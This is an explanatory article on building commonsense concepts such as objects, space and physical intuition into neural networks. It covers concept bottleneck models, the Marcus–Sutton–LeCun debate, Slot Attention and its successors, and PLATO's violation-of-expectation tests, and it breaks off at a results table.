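# Building commonsense concepts into neural networks by design

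## What it means to build a concept into a neural network

Building a concept into a neural network means giving the concept a fixed place in the network's structure or training objective before training ends. The concept may be general, such as the idea that a scene consists of separate objects, or specific, such as the red crown on a bird's head. Engineers usually choose a general-purpose network instead, train it on a large amount of data, and let it form whatever internal distinctions help with the task. Researchers who build concepts in usually hope that the network will need less data, cope better with unfamiliar situations, or work in a way that a person can inspect and correct. Other researchers think the effort is misguided, and the disagreement predates current AI systems.

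### Networks, representations and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each category. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each resulting number is called a unit, and all the numbers a layer produces for a given input are that layer's representation of the input. According to Browning and LeCun's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the representations of chairs in a trained classifier lie close together, so the network can recognise a new chair by its nearness to the others.

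The training objective measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. A training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect this measure, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. An ordinary objective doesn't constrain what the units in the middle of the network represent. A network that separates two species of bird by some unnamed mixture of textures can score just as well as one that uses the colour of the crown.

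Many settings of a network's weights will fit the same training data equally well but produce different outputs on new data. An inductive bias is anything in a design that makes the network favour some of those settings over others. Every learning system has one. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, bases this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory implying that no single way of generalising is best for every problem. Building a concept in and learning it from scratch are therefore two ends of a scale.

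Convolution, the device behind most image recognition of the 2010s, shows how an inductive bias works in practice. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer with an output for every position. If each output has its own weight for each pixel, the layer has 100 million weights and must learn about every part of the image separately. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, at every position:

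output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · input(i + a, j + b), summed over the nine cells (a, b) of the grid.

The layer now has nine weights. Because w does not depend on i or j, sliding the picture sideways slides the output by the same amount, except near the edges. A network that learned a pattern in one corner of its training photographs will also detect it in the opposite corner, without training examples there.

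### Two kinds of commonsense concept

A commonsense concept is a category that ordinary people use to describe the world. Common sense is broader. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines it as the ability to use everyday, experiential knowledge effectively for practical ends, and argues that a large store of obvious facts does not amount to that ability. Likewise, a network with a good unit for "solid" might still plan foolishly around solid things.

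One group of concepts consists of basic categories such as object, solidity, agent and cause. Designers who work with them borrow heavily from developmental psychology, especially the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that infants start life with a few specialised systems for understanding the world. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, proposed four systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and thought there might be a fifth. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six. In an email that Marcus quotes, she describes each system as a set of interconnected abstract variables. The system for agents, for instance, links intentions, actions and what an agent can perceive. She doubts there are many more than six, since an infant with many systems would have trouble telling which one applied.

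The system for objects has had the most influence on network design. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), from the American defence research agency DARPA, gives its three principles. Objects hold together as they move (cohesion), they travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and they move only when something touches them (contact). Psychologists test for these expectations by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring their surprise. AI researchers have since adopted this method, called violation of expectation, to test networks.

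Not all psychologists accept the hypothesis. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that it assumes innateness and leaves unexplained how the systems develop. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024), who are nativists themselves, find six systems too restrictive. An engineer can use the list without settling this debate. Gunning points out that researchers who reject separate, self-contained systems still agree that these abilities emerge early and that later learning rests on them, which is reason enough to try them as starting points.

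The other group consists of everyday attributes with names, such as "striped", "long-billed" and "has a red crown". Designers choose these because a person can check whether they are present in a photograph, not because infants are thought to be born with them. A built-in "red crown" mostly helps people inspect and correct the network, while a built-in notion of "object" mostly helps the network learn and generalise. Designers tend to build basic categories into the network's architecture without telling it where the objects are, but attributes usually require concept labels, which record whether each training example has the attribute.

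### Three ways to handle a red crown

Suppose an engineer wants a network that identifies birds from photographs, and wants the concept "red crown" to figure in it somehow.

She can reserve a unit for it. Annotators mark every training photograph according to whether the bird has a red crown, and the training objective becomes

total loss = species loss + λ · concept loss,

where the concept loss penalises the reserved unit whenever it disagrees with the annotators, and λ sets how much that matters compared with naming the species. She does the same for wing colour, bill shape and so on, and lets the last part of the network see only these units. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe this arrangement, the concept bottleneck model, as a chain of three functions: one extracts features from the image, one turns features into concepts, and one turns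 concepts into a prediction. With such a network she can read off that the red-crown unit stands at 0.9. She can also perform an intervention, which means setting the unit to a value of her choosing, such as zero, and observing how the output changes.

Alternatively, she can train the network on species names alone and search for the concept afterwards. She collects photographs with and without red crowns, records the network's internal representation of each, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains some information about red crowns, but the network may not use it. As Lee and colleagues note, a separately trained classifier may pick up a correlation instead of the concept. If most of the red-crowned birds in the photographs are woodpeckers clinging to trunks, the classifier may be detecting bark rather than red crowns.

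Or she can add a rule, "a red crown suggests species X", perhaps by penalizing the network whenever it detects a red crown but gives species X a low score. This is a form of knowledge injection. The rule relates a concept to a species, whereas when she only reserved a unit, the network had to learn from the data which species have red crowns.

Reserving a unit and adding a rule are not sharply distinct. The rule cannot operate unless something in the network supplies a value for "red crown", so an engineer who adds the rule often has to add the unit as well. Conversely, the weight from the red-crown unit to the score for species X in the last layer of a concept bottleneck is already a graded version of the rule. If she sets that weight by hand, she has injected a fact. The distinction is even less clear for basic categories, since one could describe convolution as a concept of place or as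 the statement that moving a thing does not change what it is.

Marcus runs into the same difficulty with an equation he proposes for any mind, natural or artificial: cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a is innate algorithms, r is innate formats of representation, k is innate knowledge and e is experience. A reserved unit would seem to belong under r and a rule under k, but when he applies the equation to a real system, he assigns its tree search to both a and r. A workable convention is to call an addition a built-in concept if it gives a category its own place in the network, and knowledge injection if it is a statement about categories.

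It is easier to distinguish building a concept in from searching for it afterwards. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The reserved red-crown unit meets this condition, but a classifier fitted alongside a finished network does not. Some designs add a side channel, a second path for information that the named concepts do not cover. Gao and colleagues still count these as intrinsic, although the concepts then match the computation less closely. A unit can meet their criterion and still represent the wrong thing, because the criterion covers only where a component sits and whether it has an effect.

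### Architectural counterparts of basic concepts

Basic categories often have no labels to train on, so the concept has to be built into the structure of the computation. The table lists five of these categories with the best-known attempts to build them in.

| Basic concept | Counterpart | How the design expresses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Convolution | The same small filter runs at every position, so a pattern counts the same wherever it appears. |
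| Objects | Slots | A small set of vectors divides the image among its members, ideally one vector per object. |
| Interaction | Graph network | Each object is a node, and one shared function computes the effect along every link between two nodes. |
| Conserved quantities | Hamiltonian network | The network learns a single energy function, and motion follows from its derivatives. |
| Agents | Goal-inference module | One part estimates an agent's goal from its past actions, and another uses the estimate to predict the next action. |

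Each architectural counterpart captures only part of its concept. Convolution does not build in distance, containment or the idea that one thing can be behind another. Slots divide a scene into objects, but they do not build in the assumption that those objects are solid or continue to exist out of sight.

The Hamiltonian network gives the strongest guarantee of the five, and also shows what a guarantee can cost. Write q for the positions of the objects, p for their momenta and H(q, p) for the energy function that the network learns. The design fixes the motion by Hamilton's equations from classical mechanics, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. The rate of change of H is then

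dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0,

whatever the weights are. The learned energy stays constant before the network has seen any data at all (numerical error aside). For a frictionless pendulum this is exactly right. For a ball that rolls to a halt on a carpet it is wrong, and because the constraint holds for every setting of the weights, no amount of training on carpets will teach the basic version about friction.

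### Whether to build concepts in at all

Marcus has been the most persistent advocate of building concepts in, often together with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, called for systems that grasp time, space and causality from the moment they are assembled. Their book *Rebooting AI*, published the same year, also counts a "core understanding of physical objects" as part of common sense (quoted in Trujillo, *A phenomenological reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*). They argue that such concepts form a framework needed to organize other facts. For example, everyone knows that an animal occupies one region of space at a time and that two animals cannot ordinarily be in the same place at once, though hardly anyone has been taught this. To illustrate the lack of this framework, Marcus and Davis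 cited a Google search on whether George Washington owned a computer, which failed to bring up the answer. This is weak evidence, since a search engine's failure in 2019 shows little about what a network could learn with more data or a better objective.

Marcus had earlier drawn up a list of ten candidates for innate machinery in AI, combining his own proposals with Spelke's. The list includes objects, causality and what objects can be used for, as well as more formal items such as operations over variables and the distinction between a type and its instances. He later called the omission of time glaring. His position has changed little since, and Simanaitis (2025) quotes him still recommending that developers build in time, space and causality.

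DARPA's paper often appears alongside these proposals, but Gunning doesn't commit to a particular method in it. He suggests building models that handle objects, agents and places as well as children up to 18 months old do, and testing them against milestones that psychologists have established. He would accept strategies ranging from pre-built models to learning everything from scratch. He also criticizes Cyc, a 35-year effort to write common sense down in formal logic. In his view, it failed to become generally useful mainly because its black-or-white symbols never quite matched the human concepts they stood for.

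Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), draws a much broader lesson from such history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the domain into the system, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a method that relies on search or learning with far more computation overtakes theirs. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which favors methods that can use more of it. His conclusion applies directly to the designs in the table, because he lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things developers should not build in. He argues that they should build in only the general methods by which a system can discover such things.

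Sutton's history is serious evidence, but it counts more strongly against some kinds of built-in knowledge than others. In his examples from games and speech, the losing side supplied detailed expertise, such as knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. A network that learns nearly everything and has one general constraint on its wiring is different from those systems, so the record of chess programs is only indirect evidence about it. Sutton grants that modern vision networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is a very successful built-in symmetry. So he and his opponents disagree about how much to build in and how long it will help.

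Both sides also cite computer Go as evidence. Sutton considers it a victory for search and learning over human knowledge. Marcus examined AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program whose makers said it had started from a blank slate, and listed what its programmers had supplied: the rules, the structure of the board, convolutional layers, a tree search, and a special procedure for the board's rotations and reflections. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus suspected that it would fail at Go, but nobody had reported testing this. Supporting his argument would require an ablation, which means training or running the same network without one component to see what that component contributes. Marcus acknowledged that he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across a broad range of problems.

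Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks, holds a position that is easy to caricature. He debated Marcus in October 2017 at an NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness event titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*. According to Marcus, his opponent, LeCun replied that none of the ten items on the list needed to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun had written in 1989 that generalisation improves as built-in knowledge increases.

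LeCun clarified his view in a discussion at Stanford four months later. *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (See, 2018), written by the moderator, reports that he called structure a "necessary evil" because the assumptions behind it are always wrong for some of the data. He claimed that a network without the structural constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. His example was the human brain, which has no innate convolution yet learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does. The linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning called structure a "necessary good" that lets a system learn more from less data. Both men thought structure made learning more efficient, so their views were closer than those labels suggest. They disagreed about whether structure would still be worth having once unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, had improved.

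LeCun's own programme has since produced support for both sides. In a recent interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls hoping that a system trained to predict video would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text, so he proposes having the network predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. This design builds in structure but no named concept. He also appeals to infants: most six-month-olds do not yet expect every unsupported object to fall, whereas ten-month-olds do, after months of dropping toys from their high chairs. This is evidence against an innate concept of gravity, but not against innate concepts of cohesion or continuity, which core knowledge theorists claim appear much earlier.

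Marcus, Sutton and LeCun expect different experimental results. If Marcus is right, a network with the right concepts built in should keep its advantage even when trained on more data. Sutton would expect the advantage to shrink as computation grows and eventually become a handicap. LeCun would expect the built-in concepts to affect mainly how long training takes. An experiment with one network size and one dataset cannot distinguish between these predictions.

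### Five questions for every design

Experiments on particular designs can establish whether a given built-in concept works as intended, but they rarely settle the general dispute. Whether a concept works as intended breaks down into five questions with separate answers.

1. Does the design beat the same network without it, on equal data and compute? This calls for an ablation in which nothing else changes. If the version with slots also has more weights or trains for longer, the improvement may come from those.

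2. Does the network detect the concept correctly? For the bird classifier, this means comparing the red-crown unit with the judgement of annotators on photographs outside the training set. Accuracy in naming species is no substitute, because a network can reach the right species by way of wrong attributes.

3. Does the unit carry only that concept? A unit can report red crowns accurately and also smuggle in hints about the beak or the background, which later layers then exploit. Researchers call this leakage.

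4. Does changing the unit change the output as the concept implies? Some change is not enough. If the engineer sets the red-crown unit to zero, the scores of red-crowned species should fall, and the relative order of species without red crowns should stay roughly as it was.

5. Does this hold on unfamiliar data, and does it help a person? A unit trained on sharp daylight photographs may fail on blurred ones taken at dusk. And a concept that passes every technical test may still be of no use to the birdwatcher in front of the screen, which only a trial with real users can establish, by comparing the mistakes people catch with the concept readings and without them.

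## Slot Attention: representing a scene as separate objects

Slot Attention divides an image among vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. In a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, one slot should describe the cube and another the ball. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, and many later object-centric models build on it. In the paper's main experiments, the network was trained only to rebuild each image from its slots, without any information about where the objects were.

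### How the slots divide up an image

Slot Attention works on the output of an ordinary convolutional network, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small region. Convolution treats all positions alike, so the network adds a position code to each vector. Without this code, two identical red cubes at opposite ends of the picture would have the same features.

The features are x₁ to x_N and the slots are s₁ to s_K. The designer chooses K, usually one more than the largest number of objects in the training scenes. Each slot starts as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), whose mean and spread the network learns. The draws have to differ, because slots that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. But all slots share one distribution and one set of weights, so the design doesn't reserve any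 slot for a particular kind of object, such as cubes, or a particular region, such as the left half of the picture.

The module then runs a loop. It begins by scoring every feature against every slot:

M(i, j) = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D,

where k and q are learned linear maps into a space of D dimensions. A high score means that feature i matches what slot j currently describes. Next, a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, divides each feature among the slots:

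attn(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σₗ exp M(i, l), summed over all slots l.

Suppose a feature from the red cube scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, slot A receives 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88 of the feature, and slot B receives about 0.12. If B's score rises to 2, each slot gets half, even though A's score has not changed. One slot can increase its share of a feature only if the others lose some of theirs, which Locatello and colleagues call competition.

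Ordinary attention takes the softmax over the inputs instead. Each slot then has a total weight of 1 to spread over the image, and its weights don't depend on the other slots' scores. Slots A and B could both put nearly all their weight on the cube and leave the ball undescribed. When Locatello and colleagues tried this version, performance dropped significantly.

The shares now determine what goes into each slot. The module takes a weighted mean of the features,

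uⱼ = Σᵢ W(i, j) v(xᵢ), where W(i, j) = attn(i, j) / Σₗ attn(l, j), summed over all features l,

and v is another learned linear map. If slot A has a 0.88 share of two red features and a 0.12 share of a blue one, its shares add up to 1.88 and the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. So the update is about 94% red. Dividing by the total also means that a large object does not produce a larger update than a small one merely because it covers more of the image.

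A gated recurrent unit, a small learned function that mixes an old state with new information, combines uⱼ with the slot's previous value. Another small network then adjusts the result. Slot A now resembles red features more closely, so it gets a larger share of them in the next iteration. The loop runs three times during training. In Locatello and colleagues' visualisations, some slots still covered parts of several objects after the first iteration, but individual objects stood out by the second.

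Finally, a decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size layer with a colour cⱼ(p) and a mask score αⱼ(p) at every pixel p. A softmax over the slots converts the mask scores into proportions mⱼ(p), and the layers add up to the rebuilt image:

image(p) = Σⱼ mⱼ(p) cⱼ(p).

The training loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed image and the original. The masks show which slot accounts for which pixels, and researchers usually judge the model by these masks.

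### Containers without a definition of an object

The design guarantees K separate slots that share one format. The slots are interchangeable, so if two of them swap starting values, their final contents swap too and nothing else changes. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files, temporary mental records proposed in psychology that can each hold any object.

The formulas do not require a slot to hold what a person would call an object, a limitation that Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. The module could just as well cluster colours or regions of the image, and only the training task pushes it towards objects. The formulas also contain none of the principles that core knowledge theorists attribute to infants. One slot can hold two patches with a gap between them, which violates cohesion, and a module that processes single still images does not represent continuous paths.

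Slot Attention probably separates simple scenes into objects because each object takes little information to describe. A plain red cube needs one colour, one shape and one position. If two slots each held half the cube and half a ball, both would have to store two colours, two shapes and two positions. Since a slot has limited room, dividing the scene by object reduces the error in rebuilding the image. If this explanation is right, the separation depends as much on the images as on the network, and the method should have trouble with objects that aren't plain.

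### Results on simple scenes

Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same pixels. Take every pair of pixels and check whether the network's grouping and the true one agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. The Rand index, RI, is the fraction of pairs on which they agree. Random groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted index corrects for E, the average agreement of random groupings with the same group sizes:

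ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E).

A perfect match has an ARI of 1, or 100%, and random grouping scores 0 on average. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 belong to a cube and pixels 3 and 4 to a ball, but the network puts 1, 2 and 3 in one slot and 4 in another. The groupings agree on three of the six pairs of pixels. Random groupings of these sizes would also agree on three pairs on average, so the ARI is 0.

Researchers usually leave background pixels out of the calculation and call the result foreground ARI. A mask that spills from the cube onto the floor therefore does not lower the score. All the ARI scores for Slot Attention below are foreground ARI.

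| Dataset | Objects per scene | Slots | Slot Attention | Slot MLP | IODINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 (rendered 3D shapes) | up to 6 | 7 | 98.8% | 60.4% | 98.8% |
| Multi-dSprites (flat shapes) | up to 5 | 6 | 91.3% | 60.3% | 76.7% |
| Tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) | 3 | 4 | 99.5% | 25.1% | 99.2% |

The Slot MLP is the most informative comparison because it replaces Slot Attention with a plain network that fills the slots in a fixed order. Its results indicate that having several vectors is not enough to separate the objects. IODINE, an earlier object-centric model, did as well as Slot Attention on two of the datasets, but training it on CLEVR6 took about seven days on eight graphics processors, compared with about 24 hours for Slot Attention. The Tetrominoes score excludes one of five training runs, in which Slot Attention divided the images into stripes.

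The loop resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. When Locatello and colleagues reduced the loop to a version of k-means by removing the learned maps and the learned update, the score on CLEVR6 fell from 98.8% to 75.5%.

They also tested a network on more objects than it had seen in training. They trained it on CLEVR6 with seven slots, then ran it with 11 slots on CLEVR10, whose scenes contain up to ten objects. It still segmented scenes well, and did better when they ran more than three iterations. The extra slots required no retraining because every slot starts as a random draw from the same distribution, rather than from a learned distribution of its own.

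Slot Attention did not rely only on colour to separate objects. It scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6. On a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on a black background, it scored 69.4%, which was much lower than on the coloured version but about as good as earlier models.

A separate experiment tested what the slots contained by training the network to list the shape, material, colour, size and position of every object in CLEVR10. It trained on the correct lists, without masks. Average precision, a standard score for detection, was 94.3% when position was ignored. The score fell to 56.0% when the predicted position had to be within 0.5 units of the true one, in a scene six units wide, and to 10.8% when it had to be within 0.25 units. So the slots represented what the objects were much better than exactly where they were. The attention shares still separated the objects fairly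 well, with an ARI of 78.0%.

### From pixels to pretrained features

Slot Attention struggled with complicated textures and backgrounds, as Locatello and colleagues had expected. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) tested a version with a more powerful encoder on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of computer-generated scenes with scans of about 1,000 real objects on detailed backgrounds. It scored no better than a grid of regular blocks that ignores what is in the image. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes, its masks also had little to do with the contents.

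The proposed explanation is that training on pixel error leads the network to separate regions by colour instead of finding objects, because it can reduce the error quickly by getting the colours of each region roughly right. In CLEVR, a region of one colour is usually an object, but a person in a patterned shirt and dark trousers has several colours, and the trousers may match the sofa.

The remedy, a model called DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes what the decoder has to rebuild. The new target is the output of DINO, a vision network that had already learned from the ImageNet photographs without any labels. DINO's features vary little within an object even where its colours vary a lot. If h stands for these features and y for the decoder's output, the loss is

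L = ‖y − h‖².

The table gives foreground ARI and mean best overlap. Mean best overlap pairs each true object with the predicted mask that overlaps it most, divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and averages the result over all objects. Unlike foreground ARI, it penalises a mask for spilling onto the background.

| Method | MOVi-C, ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | MOVi-E, ARI | MOVi-E, overlap |
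|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| k-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

The third row matters because it uses the same pretrained features without slots. On MOVi-C, plain clustering of these features matches DINOSAUR's overlap almost exactly, so the slots mainly help keep different objects apart. On MOVi-E, where scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, the slots improve both scores.

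An ablation showed that the new target was the crucial change. Slot Attention with a pretrained DINO encoder still produced stripes when the target was pixels. With DINO features as the target, an encoder trained from scratch reached a foreground ARI of 40.9 on COCO, compared with 40.5 for a pretrained encoder. DINOSAUR's notion of an object therefore comes partly from the separate containers its designers built in, but much of the information about which patches belong together came from training on ImageNet.

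DINOSAUR was a big step forward on photographs, but it still missed most objects. It correctly located at least one object in 67% of COCO images, but on average only 31% of the objects in an image. The contents of a slot also depended on engineering choices, including the type of decoder. With one type, a slot often contained several objects of the same class, such as all the people in a picture, while another type separated individuals better.

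The number of slots had a similar effect. The network merged related objects when it had too few slots and split objects into parts when it had too many. On MOVi-E, reducing the number from 24 to 11 raised foreground ARI from 65.1 to 79.3 because the network split fewer objects, even though some scenes contain 23 objects. But overlap fell from 35.5 to 32.7. A designer who sets K therefore partly decides what counts as an object, and no single K suits both a portrait and a street scene.

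### The challenge from segmentation models

While slot models were improving, other researchers trained networks to outline objects directly, using images in which masks already marked them. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared two of these segmentation models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with the best slot models. HQES had trained on about 151,000 images and SAM on 11 million, but neither had trained on MOVi. On MOVi-E, foreground ARI was 87.2 for HQES, 84.7 for SAM and 71.1 for FT-Dinosaur, an improved DINOSAUR. The gap in overlap was much wider, with HQES at 63.8, SAM at 69.7 and FT-Dinosaur at 29.9. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that segmentation had largely achieved the original aim of obtaining a separate representation for each object.

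This is strong evidence for an engineer who needs object masks, but weaker evidence on whether built-in containers help a network discover objects, because the segmentation models learned from example masks and the slot models did not. Rubinstein and colleagues question whether researchers should care about that difference. They see no reason to avoid using masks, text or depth measurements when these are available, and they point out that infants learn from motion and depth as well as from still images.

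They also tested whether separating objects improves classification when the background is misleading. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a classifier that relies on the background fails on the exceptions. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object with a mask, places it on a grey background and passes it to CLIP, a general image classifier. OCCAM then has to choose which cut-out is the bird. Accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 83.6% for CLIP alone to 92.1% with masks from FT-Dinosaur and 96.0% with masks from HQES.

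Those gains come from a version of OCCAM that uses the correct label, a major limitation that Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge. It picks the cut-out for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. Another version works without the label by picking the cut-out about which a group of classifiers is least uncertain. Its accuracy was 83.8% with FT-Dinosaur masks and 86.8% with HQES masks. On another test, ImageNet-9, it scored 84.0% and 88.6%, both below plain CLIP's 91.9%. On a third, the background subset of ImageNet-D, it raised accuracy from 17.6% to 52.4% and 60.4%. Good masks therefore help, and HQES generally supplied better ones, but a classifier also needs a way to identify the relevant object.

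Researchers who still use slots have responded with practical objections to segmentation models. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) uses slots rather than SAM2, the successor to SAM, to analyse how pictures are composed, and gives two reasons. The first is that SAM produces masks without features to describe what they contain, but this can be solved simply by running an image encoder on each cut-out, as OCCAM does. The second reason is stronger. The researchers had to adjust SAM2's settings for each image to get good masks, and the finer detail it can produce was unhelpful for studying composition. Using a fixed number of slots avoids this adjustment, but it sets the level of detail in advance, which has the drawbacks already seen in DINOSAUR.

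*Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) compared two methods for representing three-dimensional scenes. It trained its own method with an object-centric model and a rival with masks from SAM2. The rival scored higher on two measures of grouping because SAM2's masks were sharper. However, SAM2 missed objects that were absent from the first view of a scene unless someone prompted it again, whereas the object-centric method found them without prompting. The object-centric method could also recognise the same object in different scenes, which the rival could not.

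Other researchers have accepted much of the criticism. According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), no model has yet learned from scratch, on natural images, both to divide a scene into objects and to represent them. Models that divide photographs well depend on encoders already trained on millions of images. The paper therefore starts from given masks and focuses on learning a good representation of each object from few images.

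### Slots compared with general pretrained features

Slots are meant to do more than produce masks. The usual argument is that they should help a network reason about scenes and cope with new combinations of familiar things, but Rubinstein and colleagues found little evidence for most of the claimed benefits. A year earlier, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (2024) had also noted a lack of direct measurements of how useful slots are for reasoning. It proposed testing them on questions about images, alongside the features of large general-purpose vision models.

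*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared two slot models, DINOSAURv2 and SigLIPSAUR2, with the dense features of two recent encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Dense features are the full grid of vectors, not grouped into objects. A second network used each representation to answer questions about scenes with unfamiliar combinations of properties. The slot models did better on the harder tests, and generally also when training images were few or lacked variety, or when the second network had little computation available. On easier tests the dense features could match and sometimes outperform the slot models, but typically only with plenty of varied data and a larger second network.

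This comes closer to isolating the effect of slots than the comparison with segmentation models, because both sides use strong pretrained encoders and neither receives masks. The slot model still needs separate training before the second network can use it. The results on easier tests fit Sutton's expectation of a shrinking advantage. The results on harder tests give Marcus some support, although an even larger network might close that gap too. All three datasets consist of computer-generated scenes, where it is clear what the objects are and how many there are. Photographs would be a harder test, since DINOSAUR's slots often merged or split the objects in them.

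## PLATO and V-JEPA: whether learning physical common sense needs built-in objects

Slot Attention separates the objects in a still image, but it doesn't represent how objects behave over time. People expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to continue to exist, to come out on the other side and not to pass through the wall. Psychologists call this knowledge intuitive physics. A designer who wants a network to learn it has to decide whether to build in a separate representation for each object. PLATO, a network from the AI company DeepMind, has a separate code for every object, while V-JEPA, from Meta, has no part reserved for objects. The teams that tested these networks both used the violation-of-expectation test but drew nearly opposite conclusions.

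### The violation-of-expectation test

Infants cannot answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them two similar events, one of them impossible, and measure how long they look at each. In a test of continuity, a ball rolls behind a pillar, crosses a gap, passes behind a second pillar and comes out again. In the impossible version, the ball never appears in the gap but still comes out from behind the second pillar. By the age of 2.5 months, infants look longer at an object that seems to jump like this. They may do so because they prefer that display, not because they are surprised, and experimenters reduce this problem by first letting them get used to the scene.

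For a network, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The network receives the start of a video and predicts what comes next. Its "surprise" is the difference between the prediction and the actual video. The network needs no training on impossible events.

Suppose each video of the ball has 15 frames, and in the possible video the ball is visible in nine of them, including three in the gap. A network's error is 2 on each frame with a visible ball and 1 on each frame without one, so its total for the possible video is 9 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 24. In the impossible video the ball is visible in only six frames, so these errors total 6 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 21. But if the network predicts a ball in the gap, its error rises by, say, 5 on each of the three empty frames there, which brings the total to 36. The impossible video has the higher total, so the pair counts as correct. The relative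 surprise, which measures the size of the effect, is (36 − 24) / (36 + 24) = 0.2. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing gives 50%.

A network that makes no specific prediction about the gap has a total of 24 for the possible video and 21 for the impossible one, so the pair counts as wrong only because balls are harder to predict than empty gaps. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids this bias by scoring four videos together. The second possible video shows the pillars without a ball, and the second impossible one shows a ball only in the gap. The network's totals for these are 15 and 18, so the two possible videos and the two impossible ones each add up to 39.

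The tie arises because the researchers splice the impossible videos together from pieces of the possible ones, so both kinds contain the same frames in a different order. The pairs of neighbouring frames also match, so a network cannot succeed by comparing each frame only with the one before it.

### PLATO: a separate code for every object

PLATO stands for Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects. Its perception module receives a video frame and a mask for each object. It uses the mask to cut out the object's pixels, and an encoder compresses them into a code of 16 numbers. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the object's picture and mask from this code. The module can handle up to eight objects. After training, its weights stay fixed.

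A second module predicts the codes in the next frame. It keeps a memory mₖ for each object k, along with a record hₖ of all the object's codes so far. For every pair of objects k and j, it computes

r(k, j) = f(mₖ, mⱼ) + g(mₖ, hⱼ),

where f and g are learned functions. It then combines the results for all j by taking their sum and their maximum, and uses these to update mₖ and predict the next code of object k. Because the same f and g apply to every pair, what the module learns from a ball hitting a block can carry over to other collisions. Finally, the decoder turns the predicted codes into pixels, and the squared error over all pixels and frames gives the surprise.

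This structure builds in separate objects and interactions between them. PLATO still has to learn from video that objects are solid and that they continue to exist when out of sight. Its computer-generated training videos showed simple objects rolling, falling and colliding. They contained objects similar to those in the test, but none of the test events.

Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO with two "flat" models, which each had one code for the whole scene. The smaller model's code had 16 numbers, and its predictor had as many weights as PLATO's. The larger model's code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more weights than PLATO's. The table gives each model's accuracy on 5,000 sets of four videos per concept, averaged over five training runs.

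| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO | Smaller flat model | Larger flat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
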